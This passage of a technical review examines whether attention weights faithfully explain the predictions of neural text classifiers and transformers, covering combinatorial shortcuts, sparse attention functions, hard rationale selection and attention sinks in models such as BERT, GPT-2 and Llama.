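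The pattern across encoders supports mixing as a cause. With scaling, the share of words deleted in order of plain attention fell from 0.59 to 0.46 for BERT and from 0.56 to 0.48 for the LSTM. It rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.43, for the encoder that reads each word separately, which has no mixing for scaling to counteract.

### Attention as a signal in itself

Bai and colleagues proposed a different cause, which they call a *combinatorial shortcut*. Attention can encode the label in its selection of tokens, as in the earlier example of the full stop and the comma.

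To demonstrate this, the researchers added the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D" to every IMDb review and allowed attention only on these four and the review's first five tokens. The query encoded the entire review. The later layers either added up the weighted vectors or processed them with a recurrent convolutional network. The added tokens are the same in every review and carry no information, so a layer that highlights evidence should ignore them. The researchers measured the share of attention these tokens received in the training reviews, averaged over ten runs.

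| Later layers | Label | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Sum | negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| Network | positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| Network | negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

"A" had come to stand for "positive", and the other three letters for "negative". Bai and colleagues suspect that the letters took on the same meanings in repeated runs because the pretrained vector for "A" happens to be slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other three are slightly closer to "bad".

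A classifier that encodes its prediction in the position of its attention peak would fail in the opposite way from one with too much mixing. Too much mixing makes the hidden states alike, so moving the peak barely changes the output. In this classifier, moving the peak from "A" to "C" should reverse the prediction, so it would pass the shuffling test even though its heat map highlights a meaningless letter. This shortcut still requires context, but the context may enter only through the attention scores, not through the hidden states that the weights multiply.

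One remedy is to train the later layers with random attention weights, freeze them, and then train the attention layer, so that the later layers can't learn to read the label from the attention weights. The other keeps ordinary training but weights each example by $P(y)/P(y \mid a)$, where $y$ is the label and $a$ the attention distribution, so that examples count for less when their attention strongly predicts the label. With the second remedy and the network, the letters still received about 21 percent of the attention, which was more than before for positive reviews. But their share was now nearly equal for the two labels (20.5 and 20.8 percent), so it could no longer reveal much about the label.

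Bai and colleagues also applied the remedies to a system that selects ten words to explain another model's prediction. The system had access to that prediction, and they tested whether the other model would make the same one from those words alone. On IMDb, it did so 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing, because the system often selected words such as "and". Random weights raised the figure to 97 percent, and reweighting raised it to 94. But when the system selected pixels from images of the digits 3 and 8, random weights lowered the figure from 95 to 66 percent, while reweighting raised it to almost 100.

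### One text, two texts and translation

Vashishth and colleagues compared attention over a single text to a gate. They tested that explanation further by including translation tasks and by replacing the attention weights with equal ones, either after training or from the start. The translation figures are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Ordinary score | Equal weights from the start | Equal weights after training | Shuffled after training |
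|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (accuracy) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| SNLI (accuracy) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions (accuracy) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k translation (BLEU) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

For SNLI, retraining with equal weights recovers almost nothing, because the second sentence still has no route to the output. In translation, the network that writes the output also has a running state that records what it has written so far. When trained with equal weights, it keeps two thirds of its score by using an average of the source sentence. But a translator trained with ordinary attention is almost useless when that attention is removed, probably because it has learned to use a different part of the sentence at each step. An average, or attention concentrated on the wrong place, no longer provides the word needed.

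Shuffling the attention weights badly damages Tutek and Šnajder's tied classifiers even though they read only one text, so reading a single text is not enough to make the output stable. The type of task matters because it affects whether a model can succeed with interchangeable states. Most positions in a review can carry its sentiment, but a translation model has to keep the source words distinct.

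Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights inside BERT, and performance fell substantially even on tasks with a single input text. They conclude that the gate argument doesn't apply to self-attention, in which the positions of a text attend to each other. But BERT's attention layers are part of its encoder, so shuffling their weights also disrupts the hidden states. The drop in performance shows that BERT depends on how these layers mix information between positions, but not that the words it attends to most are the reasons for its decisions.

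### Whether the remedies make attention faithful

The experiments are good evidence that mixing is a large part of why predictions are insensitive to attention. Several ways of reducing mixing increased the effect of shuffling the attention weights, and adding layers to the encoder decreased that effect. This finding does not make the heat maps of ordinary classifiers any more reliable, because each remedy produces a new model.

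It is harder to establish whether the new model's maps are faithful. Shuffling is a weak test of this because separating the hidden states makes the output likely to respond to the weights, and a classifier that uses a shortcut would respond too. Tests that involve words are more convincing, and diversity training did fairly well on them. Results also vary by model. When Jukić and colleagues measured agreement between gradient-based scoring methods for DistilBERT on SST, the average Pearson correlation was 0.28 without a remedy, 0.27 with the conicity penalty and 0.60 with tying. On IMDb, the conicity penalty lowered agreement for the BiLSTM from 0.72 to 0.64. Agreement between methods is only indirect evidence, as Jukić and colleagues acknowledge.

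Deletion tests have a weakness when they are used to compare different models. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that weight × gradient with task-scaling needed fewer deletions to flip decisions than three other importance measures in 40 of 50 comparisons. However, the other measures were tested on classifiers without scaling. When the researchers added scaling to those classifiers, the other measures also needed fewer deletions than before in most cases. Scaling may therefore have made decisions easier to flip in general, in which case some of the improvement came from a more fragile classifier rather than a better explanation.

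Tutek and Šnajder say their own method is "by no means foolproof" and that a single bad explanation could have consequences when people rely on it to make decisions. They call for datasets in which people have marked the relevant words. Such datasets would test an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

Another remedy is to train the model on the tests themselves. Bibal and colleagues describe a translation system by Moradi and colleagues (2021) whose training loss penalizes unfaithful attention. Three interventions measure faithfulness: removing the largest weight, making the weights equal and shuffling them. The system scored better on this measure and translated better. But after a model has been trained on these interventions, passing them is no longer independent evidence that its attention is faithful.

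## Forcing attention onto fewer words

Even a sharply peaked softmax heat map has many small weights, and these often mattered in Serrano and Smith's removal tests. Some researchers have replaced softmax with functions that set many weights to exactly zero. A hidden state with a weight of zero adds nothing to the vector that the output layer receives. These researchers hope that the few words left on the heat map are the reason for the prediction.

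### Attention weights of exactly zero

Martins and Astudillo (2016) introduced one such function, *sparsemax*, in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. It returns the attention distribution that is closest to the scores themselves:

$$\text{sparsemax}(e) = \arg\min_{a} \lVert a - e \rVert^2$$

where $a$ can be any list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The solution subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

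$$a_t = \max(0,\ e_t - \tau)$$

Suppose four tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −1. If only the first two are above the threshold, then $(2.0 - \tau) + (1.5 - \tau) = 1$, so $\tau$ is 1.25. The other two scores are below 1.25, as assumed, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Softmax would give 0.55, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.03.

Sparsemax gives all the attention to a token whose score is at least 1 higher than every other score, however long the text is. With softmax, the lead a token needs to reach a given weight grows with the text's length. In "the film was dull", the score for "dull" is 2.89 higher than the next highest, so sparsemax would give it a weight of 1.

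Two later functions let researchers adjust the sparsity. Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed $\alpha$-*entmax*:

$$a_t = \max(0,\ (\alpha - 1)e_t - \tau)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

It equals sparsemax at $\alpha = 2$, approaches softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and can produce exact zeros for any $\alpha$ above 1. Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, proposed *sparsegen*. In its simplest form, it divides the scores by $1 - \lambda$ before applying sparsemax, where $\lambda$ must be below 1. A larger $\lambda$ stretches the gaps between scores and so produces more zeros. These are the weights for the same four scores:

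| Function | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Sparsegen, $\lambda = -3$ | 0.525 | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Entmax, $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing $\lambda$ doesn't determine how sparse a trained classifier's attention will be, because a classifier trained with $\lambda = -3$ could learn scores four times as large as those of a sparsemax classifier and end up with the same weights.

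Entmax is still in use. *EntmaxKV* (2026) applies entmax's threshold rule to text generation, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies entmax on long inputs.

#### What a zero changes in training

With softmax, a training step changes a token's score in proportion to its current weight. The derivative of sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo worked out, has no such factor. In the notation used earlier, where $s_t$ is the push of position $t$, the change in a score is proportional to

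$$(1-p)\; y\,(s_t - \bar{s})$$

if the position has a nonzero weight, and is zero otherwise. Here $\bar{s}$ is the plain average of the pushes at the positions with nonzero weights. A word that has dropped out therefore gets no training signal from that text, even if its hidden state pushes harder towards the correct label than any other. It can return only if updates from other positions or other texts change the parameters that compute its score.

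#### What a zero guarantees

If a classifier reads each word separately and has a fixed query, deleting all the words with zero weight doesn't change its output, because the other words' scores and the threshold stay the same. The remaining words are therefore sufficient for the prediction, although other words might have been sufficient too. This doesn't always hold when an encoder mixes information between words, because a word with zero weight may have affected the hidden states of the words that remain.

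Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on SNLI, with attention over the first sentence of each pair. Sparsemax classified 82.20 percent of the test pairs correctly, softmax 82.08 percent and a version without attention 80.99 percent. They called the sparse selection "compact and more interpretable" and illustrated it with four pairs. In one, the first sentence describes a girl in a pink coat playing with a yellow toy golf club, and the second describes her in a blue jacket. Attention selects "a pink coat" and "yellow". The coat is a sensible reason to answer "contradiction", but "yellow" describes the golf club.

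Words with zero weight could still influence these answers. The network that reads the second sentence starts from the final state of the network that read the first, and its final state goes to the output layer without passing through attention. This route can carry much of the information needed, since the version without attention scored only about 1 point less.

### Few hidden states but many words

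In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention makes text classifiers easier to interpret. They used the IMDb, SST and 20 Newsgroups datasets, preprocessed as in Jain and Wallace's work. They trained a BiLSTM encoder and a two-layer transformer encoder, each with softmax, sparsemax and sparsegen attention.

They first measured how many words influence each hidden state. For every state, they used gradients to compute each input word's share of the influence, much as in Hidden Token Attribution. They then took the entropy of the shares and divided it by the largest possible entropy, so the result ranges from 0, when one word has all the influence, to 1, when all words have equal influence.

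| Encoder and attention | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a 179-token review, 40 equally influential words would produce an entropy of 0.71. So even if attention selects a single hidden state, the evidence in it may come from dozens of words. But the entropy doesn't show how much of the influence comes from the state's own word. A state that got 42 percent of its influence from its own word and the rest equally from the other 178 would also score 0.71.

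Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may lead the encoder to mix in more context. The table does not support this, since sparsemax lowered five of the six values. Most of the drops were small compared with the values' standard deviations, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.12.

They based the suggestion on another experiment, in which they pushed attention far from that of a trained BiLSTM on IMDb, to a JSD of 0.67. Accuracy was only 76 percent when they kept the trained parameters, but 90 percent, the same as the original's, when they trained a new model with attention just as far from the original's. The new encoder had presumably moved the information to the positions that now received attention. The drop to 76 percent also fills a gap in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, because it indicates that the original classifier depended more on where it attended than its retrained imitators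 suggest. An encoder could adapt to sparse attention in the same way, but the entropies provide no evidence that it did.

#### Agreement with word importance

Meister and colleagues repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison between attention and importance measures. On IMDb, agreement fell as they raised $\lambda$ in sparsegen. The differences between softmax and sparsemax are more mixed. Each cell gives attention's mean Kendall's tau with gradient importance, followed by its mean tau with leave-one-out importance.

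| Encoder and attention | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.35 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.34 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 / 0.20 | 0.54 / 0.05 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.47 / 0.14 | 0.67 / 0.30 |

Sparsemax lowered agreement in seven of the twelve comparisons and raised it in five. The largest changes were a drop of 0.23 for the transformer on IMDb and a rise of 0.20 for the BiLSTM on SST.

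The correlation measure also puts sparse attention at a disadvantage. Meister and colleagues used tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau for rankings with ties. Its numerator counts only the pairs of words that both rankings order, and its denominator is the geometric mean of the numbers of pairs that each ranking orders. Words with zero attention are all tied, but their importances normally differ, so pairs of these words increase the denominator without adding to the numerator.

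Suppose 13 of the 179 words in a review have nonzero weights. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) reports about that number on average for a similar classifier. Attention then orders only 2,236 of the 15,931 pairs of words, because the other pairs are tied at zero. Even if it agreed with the importance measure on all 2,236, tau-b would be only $\sqrt{2{,}236/15{,}931} = 0.37$. Softmax attention has no ties, so its tau-b could reach 1. Some of the fall in agreement would therefore occur even if sparse attention selected exactly the right words.

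Ties instead raise agreement when attention is compared with the importance of hidden states. For the BiLSTM, sparsemax raised agreement between attention and the gradient importance of hidden states from about 0.8 to about 0.98 on all three datasets. A state with zero weight also has zero importance, so both rankings tie the same positions. Sparse attention identifies the hidden states that matter largely because of how the layer works.

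#### A conclusion with the wrong sign

Meister and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely importance is spread over the input words. The correlation between this entropy and $\lambda$ ranged from −0.675 to −0.935 for the BiLSTM and from −0.409 to −0.830 for the transformer. They concluded that importance becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser.

The printed correlations support the opposite conclusion. The paper states that a larger $\lambda$ encourages more sparsity, so a negative correlation means importance was concentrated on fewer words when attention was sparser. The preprint and the conference version by Meister and colleagues have the same signs and conclusion. Laha and colleagues' formula confirms the direction of $\lambda$, although one sentence in their paper reverses the two limits of $\lambda$. Either the correlations have the wrong sign, the experiments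 used $\lambda$ with the opposite meaning, or the conclusion is wrong, and the published material doesn't show which.

If the experiments reversed $\lambda$, the downward trend in agreement on IMDb would be reversed too. The comparisons between softmax and sparsemax do not involve $\lambda$, so two findings still stand. Hidden states draw on many words with either function, and the entropy of word importance was high in every model, so sparse attention did not reduce the prediction to a few influential words. The stronger claim, that sparsity makes attention a worse explanation, rests on the disputed correlations and on a measure that penalizes ties.

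### Recovering the prediction from the selected words

Treviso and Martins used a different test and judged sparse attention more favourably. They treat explanation as communication. An *explainer* selects words from the text, and a *layperson* sees only those words, in no particular order, and guesses the classifier's prediction. The score is the percentage of correct guesses. The layperson was usually a simple linear model that they trained on such selections.

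The classifiers were recurrent networks with attention. For SNLI, the layperson also saw the whole second sentence. The first four rows of the table use a fixed number of words (5 for SST, 4 for SNLI and 10 for the others), and the last row uses every word with a nonzero weight.

| Classifier and selected words | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, random words | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
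| Softmax, top words by gradient × input | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Softmax, top words by attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| Sparsemax, top words by attention | 85.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| Sparsemax, all words with attention | 85.2 | 93.2 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 82.0 |

Attention beat the gradient ranking on every dataset. Sparsemax improved the score only slightly except on SNLI, and on AG News the score fell. Treviso and Martins warn that scores are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, because some classifiers are easier to imitate than others. The softmax and sparsemax models are different classifiers, so even the gain on SNLI may not come from better explanations.

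Sparsemax has the practical advantage that nobody has to choose how many words to keep. It kept an average of 2.6 words per text on SST, 12.9 on IMDb and 23.9 on Yelp. But using a fixed number did little harm to softmax. When people took the layperson's role for 200 IMDb reviews, they recovered 89.25 percent of the softmax classifier's predictions from its top 5 words and 87.75 percent of the sparsemax classifier's from an average of 12.8 words.

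These results don't contradict those of Meister and colleagues, who acknowledge them in a footnote to their preprint. A layperson who sees "terrible" will guess "negative" whether or not the classifier relied on that word, and Treviso and Martins describe successful communication as a criterion of plausibility. They expect sparse attention to be more faithful because the mechanism that selects the words also influences the decision. This is true of hidden states but not of words, because the recurrent encoders in their classifiers mix information from other words into each hidden state.

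Their most successful explainer shows how far the score can depart from faithfulness. They trained an explainer and a layperson together to maximize the score, and gave the explainer the classifier's prediction for some of the texts. To prevent a private code between the two, they took precautions such as banning common function words from the selection. They also added a loss term that ties the explainer to the classifier's internal states. People recovered 96.75 percent of the predictions from an average of only 2.7 words per IMDb review, far more than from any attention map. But this explainer is a separate network, and the classifier never used its selection. On SNLI, people recovered only 58 percent with the same method, while the machine layperson recovered 93.5 percent, so the two networks had apparently developed a code that people could not follow.

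On SNLI, human laypeople gave the correct answer 83.25 percent of the time when they saw only the words that other people had highlighted, an average of 2.8 words. They were about as accurate with the words that sparsemax selected, at 85 percent, but saw an average of 8 words. The people who highlighted the words were explaining the true label, so this comparison again concerns plausibility.

### Sharp attention to the wrong segment

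Neither of these studies could check attention against a known correct answer, because nobody knows which words a film review's label depends on. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built tasks where the answer is known because a single segment determines the label, as in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's mosaics. A *focus network* scores each segment separately, and a *classification network* receives the weighted sum of the segments. The focus counts as correct if the relevant segment has the highest score.

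In their first demonstrations, the segments are points in a plane and attention uses softmax. They found three ways for a model to classify perfectly with only about 70 percent correct focus:

- The focus network can mistake one class for background. With three classes, it gave high scores to relevant segments of the first and third but often scored background segments above those of the second. The weighted sums for the second class still looked different from the others, so the classification network could recognize them.
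- The focus network can be too simple to separate relevant segments from background, while the classification network learns to compensate for its errors.
- The classification network can be powerful enough to classify a plain average of the segments. It then reaches high accuracy before the focus network has learned anything useful.

These failures don't involve context mixing, because the focus network processes each segment separately. In the first case, a heat map would regularly highlight background for one class, and readers couldn't detect this from the model's perfect accuracy.

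In preliminary experiments, Pandey and colleagues noticed that attention was usually diffuse when the focus was wrong but the prediction was right. This suggests that sparser attention might help. They tested the idea on mosaics of nine CIFAR-10 images, using sparsemax, a loss term that penalizes high entropy, and hard attention, which classifies from a single image. They also tried spherical softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the square of its score. They averaged their results over three runs.

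| Attention | Accuracy (%) | Correct focus (%) | Entropy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 1.03 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 0.81 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 0.49 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 1.06 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 0.07 |

Sparsemax improved the focus considerably, but probably not because it is sparse. Spherical softmax improved the focus about as much, though its attention was as diffuse as ordinary softmax's. The entropy penalty rewards any sharp peak, even one on the wrong image, and it made attention sharper but not more accurate.

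The improvement also depended on the design. When the model averaged processed features of the images instead of the images themselves, correct focus was 86.2 percent with softmax and 85.5 percent with sparsemax. On an artificial dataset of points, the figures were 77.8 and 77.1 percent. Sparse attention may even make errors harder to notice. If diffuse attention is a sign of wrong focus, a function that always produces a short list removes that sign without necessarily correcting the error.

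### Selecting words before the classifier reads them

Sparse attention selects hidden states after the encoder has mixed information from different words. A classifier can instead select words first and encode only those. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that give reasons, calls this *hard selection*. One module extracts pieces of the text, and a second predicts from those pieces alone.

Lei and colleagues trained a model to predict a text's label from a selection of its words in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). A network called the generator reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being selected. The model selects words at random according to these probabilities, and a second network predicts the label from the selected words. Training rewards correct predictions and short selections, and it needs no examples of good selections. A survey, *Learning with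 Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), reports that the model performed about as well as with the full text while using at most 30 percent of it in most cases.

Unlike sparse attention, this design guarantees that the selected words are sufficient for the second network's prediction. If the selection omits "dull", none of that network's hidden states contains information from "dull". But the generator has read the omitted words, and its selection can reveal information about them, as in Bai and colleagues' word-selecting system. Hard selection therefore shows which words the second network used, but not why the generator selected them.

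Training is also harder because each word is either selected or not, so gradient descent cannot adjust the selection smoothly. Instead, training relies on estimates, from random samples, of which selections work well. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) notes that these estimates can vary widely because there are so many selections to sample from. Even a 19-word sentence has $2^{19}$, or 524,288, possible selections.

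Treviso and Martins's comparison included the model of Lei and colleagues and HardKuma, a later variant that samples from a different distribution. The table gives the results for IMDb, and its last column shows how often people recovered the prediction from the selected words. Differences in that column may partly reflect how predictable each classifier is.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Words selected | Predictions people recovered (%) |
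|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax attention | 91.5 | 12.8 | 87.75 |
| Lei and colleagues | 87.0 | 39.4 | 79.00 |
| HardKuma | 91.1 | 24.3 | 83.75 |

The hard selections were longer and less informative to people, but only they contain everything the final classifier read. The sparsemax map is shorter partly because each selected hidden state can carry information from words that get zero weight.

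## Attention that concentrates on tokens without content

Most classifiers in the experiments so far have one attention layer, and its peak often falls on a word like "waste" that a reader would accept as a reason for a bad review. A transformer has many attention layers, and much of their attention falls on tokens that wouldn't explain a bad review, such as full stops or a marker at the start of the text.

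### Attention inside a transformer

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention *heads* that work in parallel and a feed-forward network that processes every position separately. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$. The BiLSTM classifier has one attention distribution per text, but a transformer head has one per token because every position has its own query. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 18,432 distributions for a text of 128 tokens.

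The layer adds the heads' results to the hidden state that was already there. Leaving out some normalization steps, the new state is

$$h_i' = h_i + \sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_j a_{ij}\, f(h_j)$$

where $f(h_j)$ is the value at position $j$ after the head's output transformation. The first term is the *residual connection*, which carries the old state past the attention layer. If a head adds almost nothing, the position simply keeps what it had. The BiLSTM classifier has no such path, because its output layer receives only the weighted sum.

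In BERT, each position can attend to the whole text. Language models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, have a *causal mask*, which restricts each position to itself and earlier positions. As a result, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to, and it can attend only to itself.

### From separators to the first token

BERT's input includes a separator token after each passage. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured attention in 1,000 Wikipedia segments and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. Two separators among 128 tokens would together get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly.

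Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to a separator is a *no-op*, a way for a head to do nothing. In one head, for example, direct objects attend most to the right verb 87 percent of the time, while words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator. Gradients also supported the idea, since small changes in the attention to separators hardly affected BERT's loss from layer 5 on. Clark and colleagues doubted that separators collect a summary of each passage for other positions to use, because the separators gave more than 90 percent of their own attention to separators.

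*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) gave the phenomenon its current name, "attention sink". It showed that a language model keeping only the most recent tokens in memory works poorly unless it also keeps the first few tokens of the text, even if those tokens mean little.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 210 studies, reports that the first token often gets the most attention in 98 percent of heads in Llama and other common models. The figure comes from *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract also refers to 98 percent of heads, but the body uses the more cautious wording "up to 98% of the time". The paper measures how often the first token has the largest weight across all query-head pairs.

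Counting how often a token has the largest weight doesn't measure how large that weight is. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a weight of 0.01 can be the largest. Kaul and colleagues report that in GPT-2 Medium, the first token had the largest weight in 76 percent of pairs and received 52 percent of all attention.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80 percent of their attention on average. That share was 46 percent for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 73 percent with 70 billion and 78 percent with 405 billion. In the largest model, the first token therefore receives at least 62 percent of all attention (0.78 × 0.8).

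### Somewhere to put the attention

The most common explanation is that softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute for some token must still attend to something. A sink can absorb this attention without much effect.

Kaul and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 models with a modified function, *softmax-1*, which lets the weights add up to less than 1:

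$$a_t = \frac{\exp(e_t)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

If four tokens all have a score of −3, softmax gives each a weight of 0.25. Softmax-1 gives each about 0.04, so the weights total about 0.17 instead of 1. In a model with 130 million parameters, replacing softmax with softmax-1 cut the first token's share of attention from 46 to 4 percent.

They also tested why the first token becomes the sink. A model without position information still had a sink, though a weaker one. When they removed the causal mask among the first ten tokens, the sink moved to the fifth token. This suggests that the first token normally becomes the sink because it is the only one that every position can attend to.

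One head in Gemma 7B illustrates the no-op. Barbero and colleagues found that it attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's was the longest and the marker's the shortest. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token generally has much shorter keys and values than other tokens. Its short key still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

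### Weight times length

A large weight on a very short vector adds little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure a token's contribution to a head's output as the weight times the length of the transformed vector, $a_{ij}\lVert f(h_j)\rVert$. Here is an invented example:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of its vector | Contribution |
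|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| "dull" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

The word "dull" contributes more than four times as much as the separator, but a heat map of the weights would make the separator look nine times as important as "dull".

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to BERT, using 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had prepared. Separators had large weights but generally small contributions. The rank correlation between their weights and lengths was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. It was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

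Vectors also tended to be shorter for words that were more frequent in BERT's training data (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), while attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of common words like "the" in a way that a map of the weights cannot show.

In translation, researchers can check such measures against word pairs that people have marked. Kobayashi and colleagues did this for a German-to-English transformer, and the alignments they extracted were more accurate when they took vector lengths into account.

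Ignoring length is a serious mistake for sinks but usually a smaller one for other words. Within a head, lengths typically differed from their average by about 22 percent, while attention weights can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

A vector's length is still only a rough guide to its importance. In the single-layer classifier, the weight times the push is a word's exact contribution to the score, because the output layer comes next. In a transformer, more layers usually follow. A long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use, or another head's output may cancel it.

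### Keeping hidden states apart

Barbero and colleagues argue that it is useful for so many heads to do nothing because a deep network would otherwise mix its tokens too much. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this over-mixing to stirring paints until only one colour is left, and explains that residual connections slow it by repeatedly adding back each token's own state.

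Sinks can further slow the mixing of information between positions. In the earlier illustration, each of 12 layers replaced 20 percent of a position's information, which left 7 percent of the original. If nine tenths of that attention went to a token whose vector is zero, each layer would replace only 2 percent, and 78 percent of the original would remain.

In a similar mathematical argument, Barbero and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much changing one token can affect the final state at another position. The limit is a sum over all routes through the layers between the two positions, and each route contributes in proportion to the product of the attention weights along it. Attention to a sink makes these products smaller. More layers and longer texts create more routes, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should need stronger sinks.

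The Llama figures fit this prediction. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Sinks hardly formed at 128 tokens and were much more common in longer texts, although the models predicted text about equally well. This is good evidence that text length matters, but the no-op explanation could also account for it, because a longer text contains more irrelevant tokens for a head to avoid.

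A third experiment was meant to show the mixing directly. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread further through the hidden states if they had also removed the start marker. However, removing the marker may simply have damaged the model. In their small models trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without the marker still formed a sink on whatever token came first.

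### How GPT-2 produces its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to particular parts of the smallest GPT-2 model. In GPT-2, queries and keys each include a fixed vector, or *bias*, that the model learned in training. If $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the parts that depend on the text, and $b$ and $c$ are the biases, the score (before scaling) is

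$$(q_i + b)\cdot(k_j + c) = q_i\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot c + b\cdot k_j + b\cdot c$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$, so softmax cancels them. The third term, $b\cdot k_j$, doesn't depend on $i$. If it is large for some position, it raises that position's attention score from every other position that can attend to it, regardless of the text. In most deeper layers, this term is unusually large for the first position.

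GPT-2's attention concentrates on the first token because of the *position vector* the model adds to whatever token is in that position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns this vector into one with a few very large entries, and the query bias and key parameters amplify those entries specifically. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already found that attention concentrates on tokens with such entries in several models.

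Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account by changing the model while it processed 300 texts (film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code) of 40 tokens each. The table shows the average attention from the second half of each text to the first position, in layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first position the second one's position vector | 0.017 |
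| Erase the identity of the first token | 0.561 |
| Swap the processed position signals of the first two positions | 0.035 |
| Set the key parameters for the three huge entries to zero | 0.367 |
| Set the key parameters for three random entries to zero | 0.563 |

These results are strong evidence for the account, because the comparison changes in the fourth and last rows had almost no effect. The first column of a GPT-2 attention map is dark whichever word comes first, so its darkness isn't evidence about that word.

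The same account can't hold for all transformers, because many have sinks without a query bias, and Kaul and colleagues found a sink in a GPT-2 model without position vectors. Different designs apparently produce sinks in different ways, so sinks are more likely to be useful to the model than to be an accident of one design.

### Sinks that add something

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that two different calculations can produce the same dark column on an attention map. They first trained small models on two artificial tasks. In one, a head had to output zero for some tokens and copy the others. It learned to send attention from the tokens that needed a zero output to a token whose value vector shrank to almost nothing. In the other task, the model had to add information from one token to every position. All positions attended to a single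 token, but its value vector had an ordinary length. They call this second kind a *broadcast* sink.

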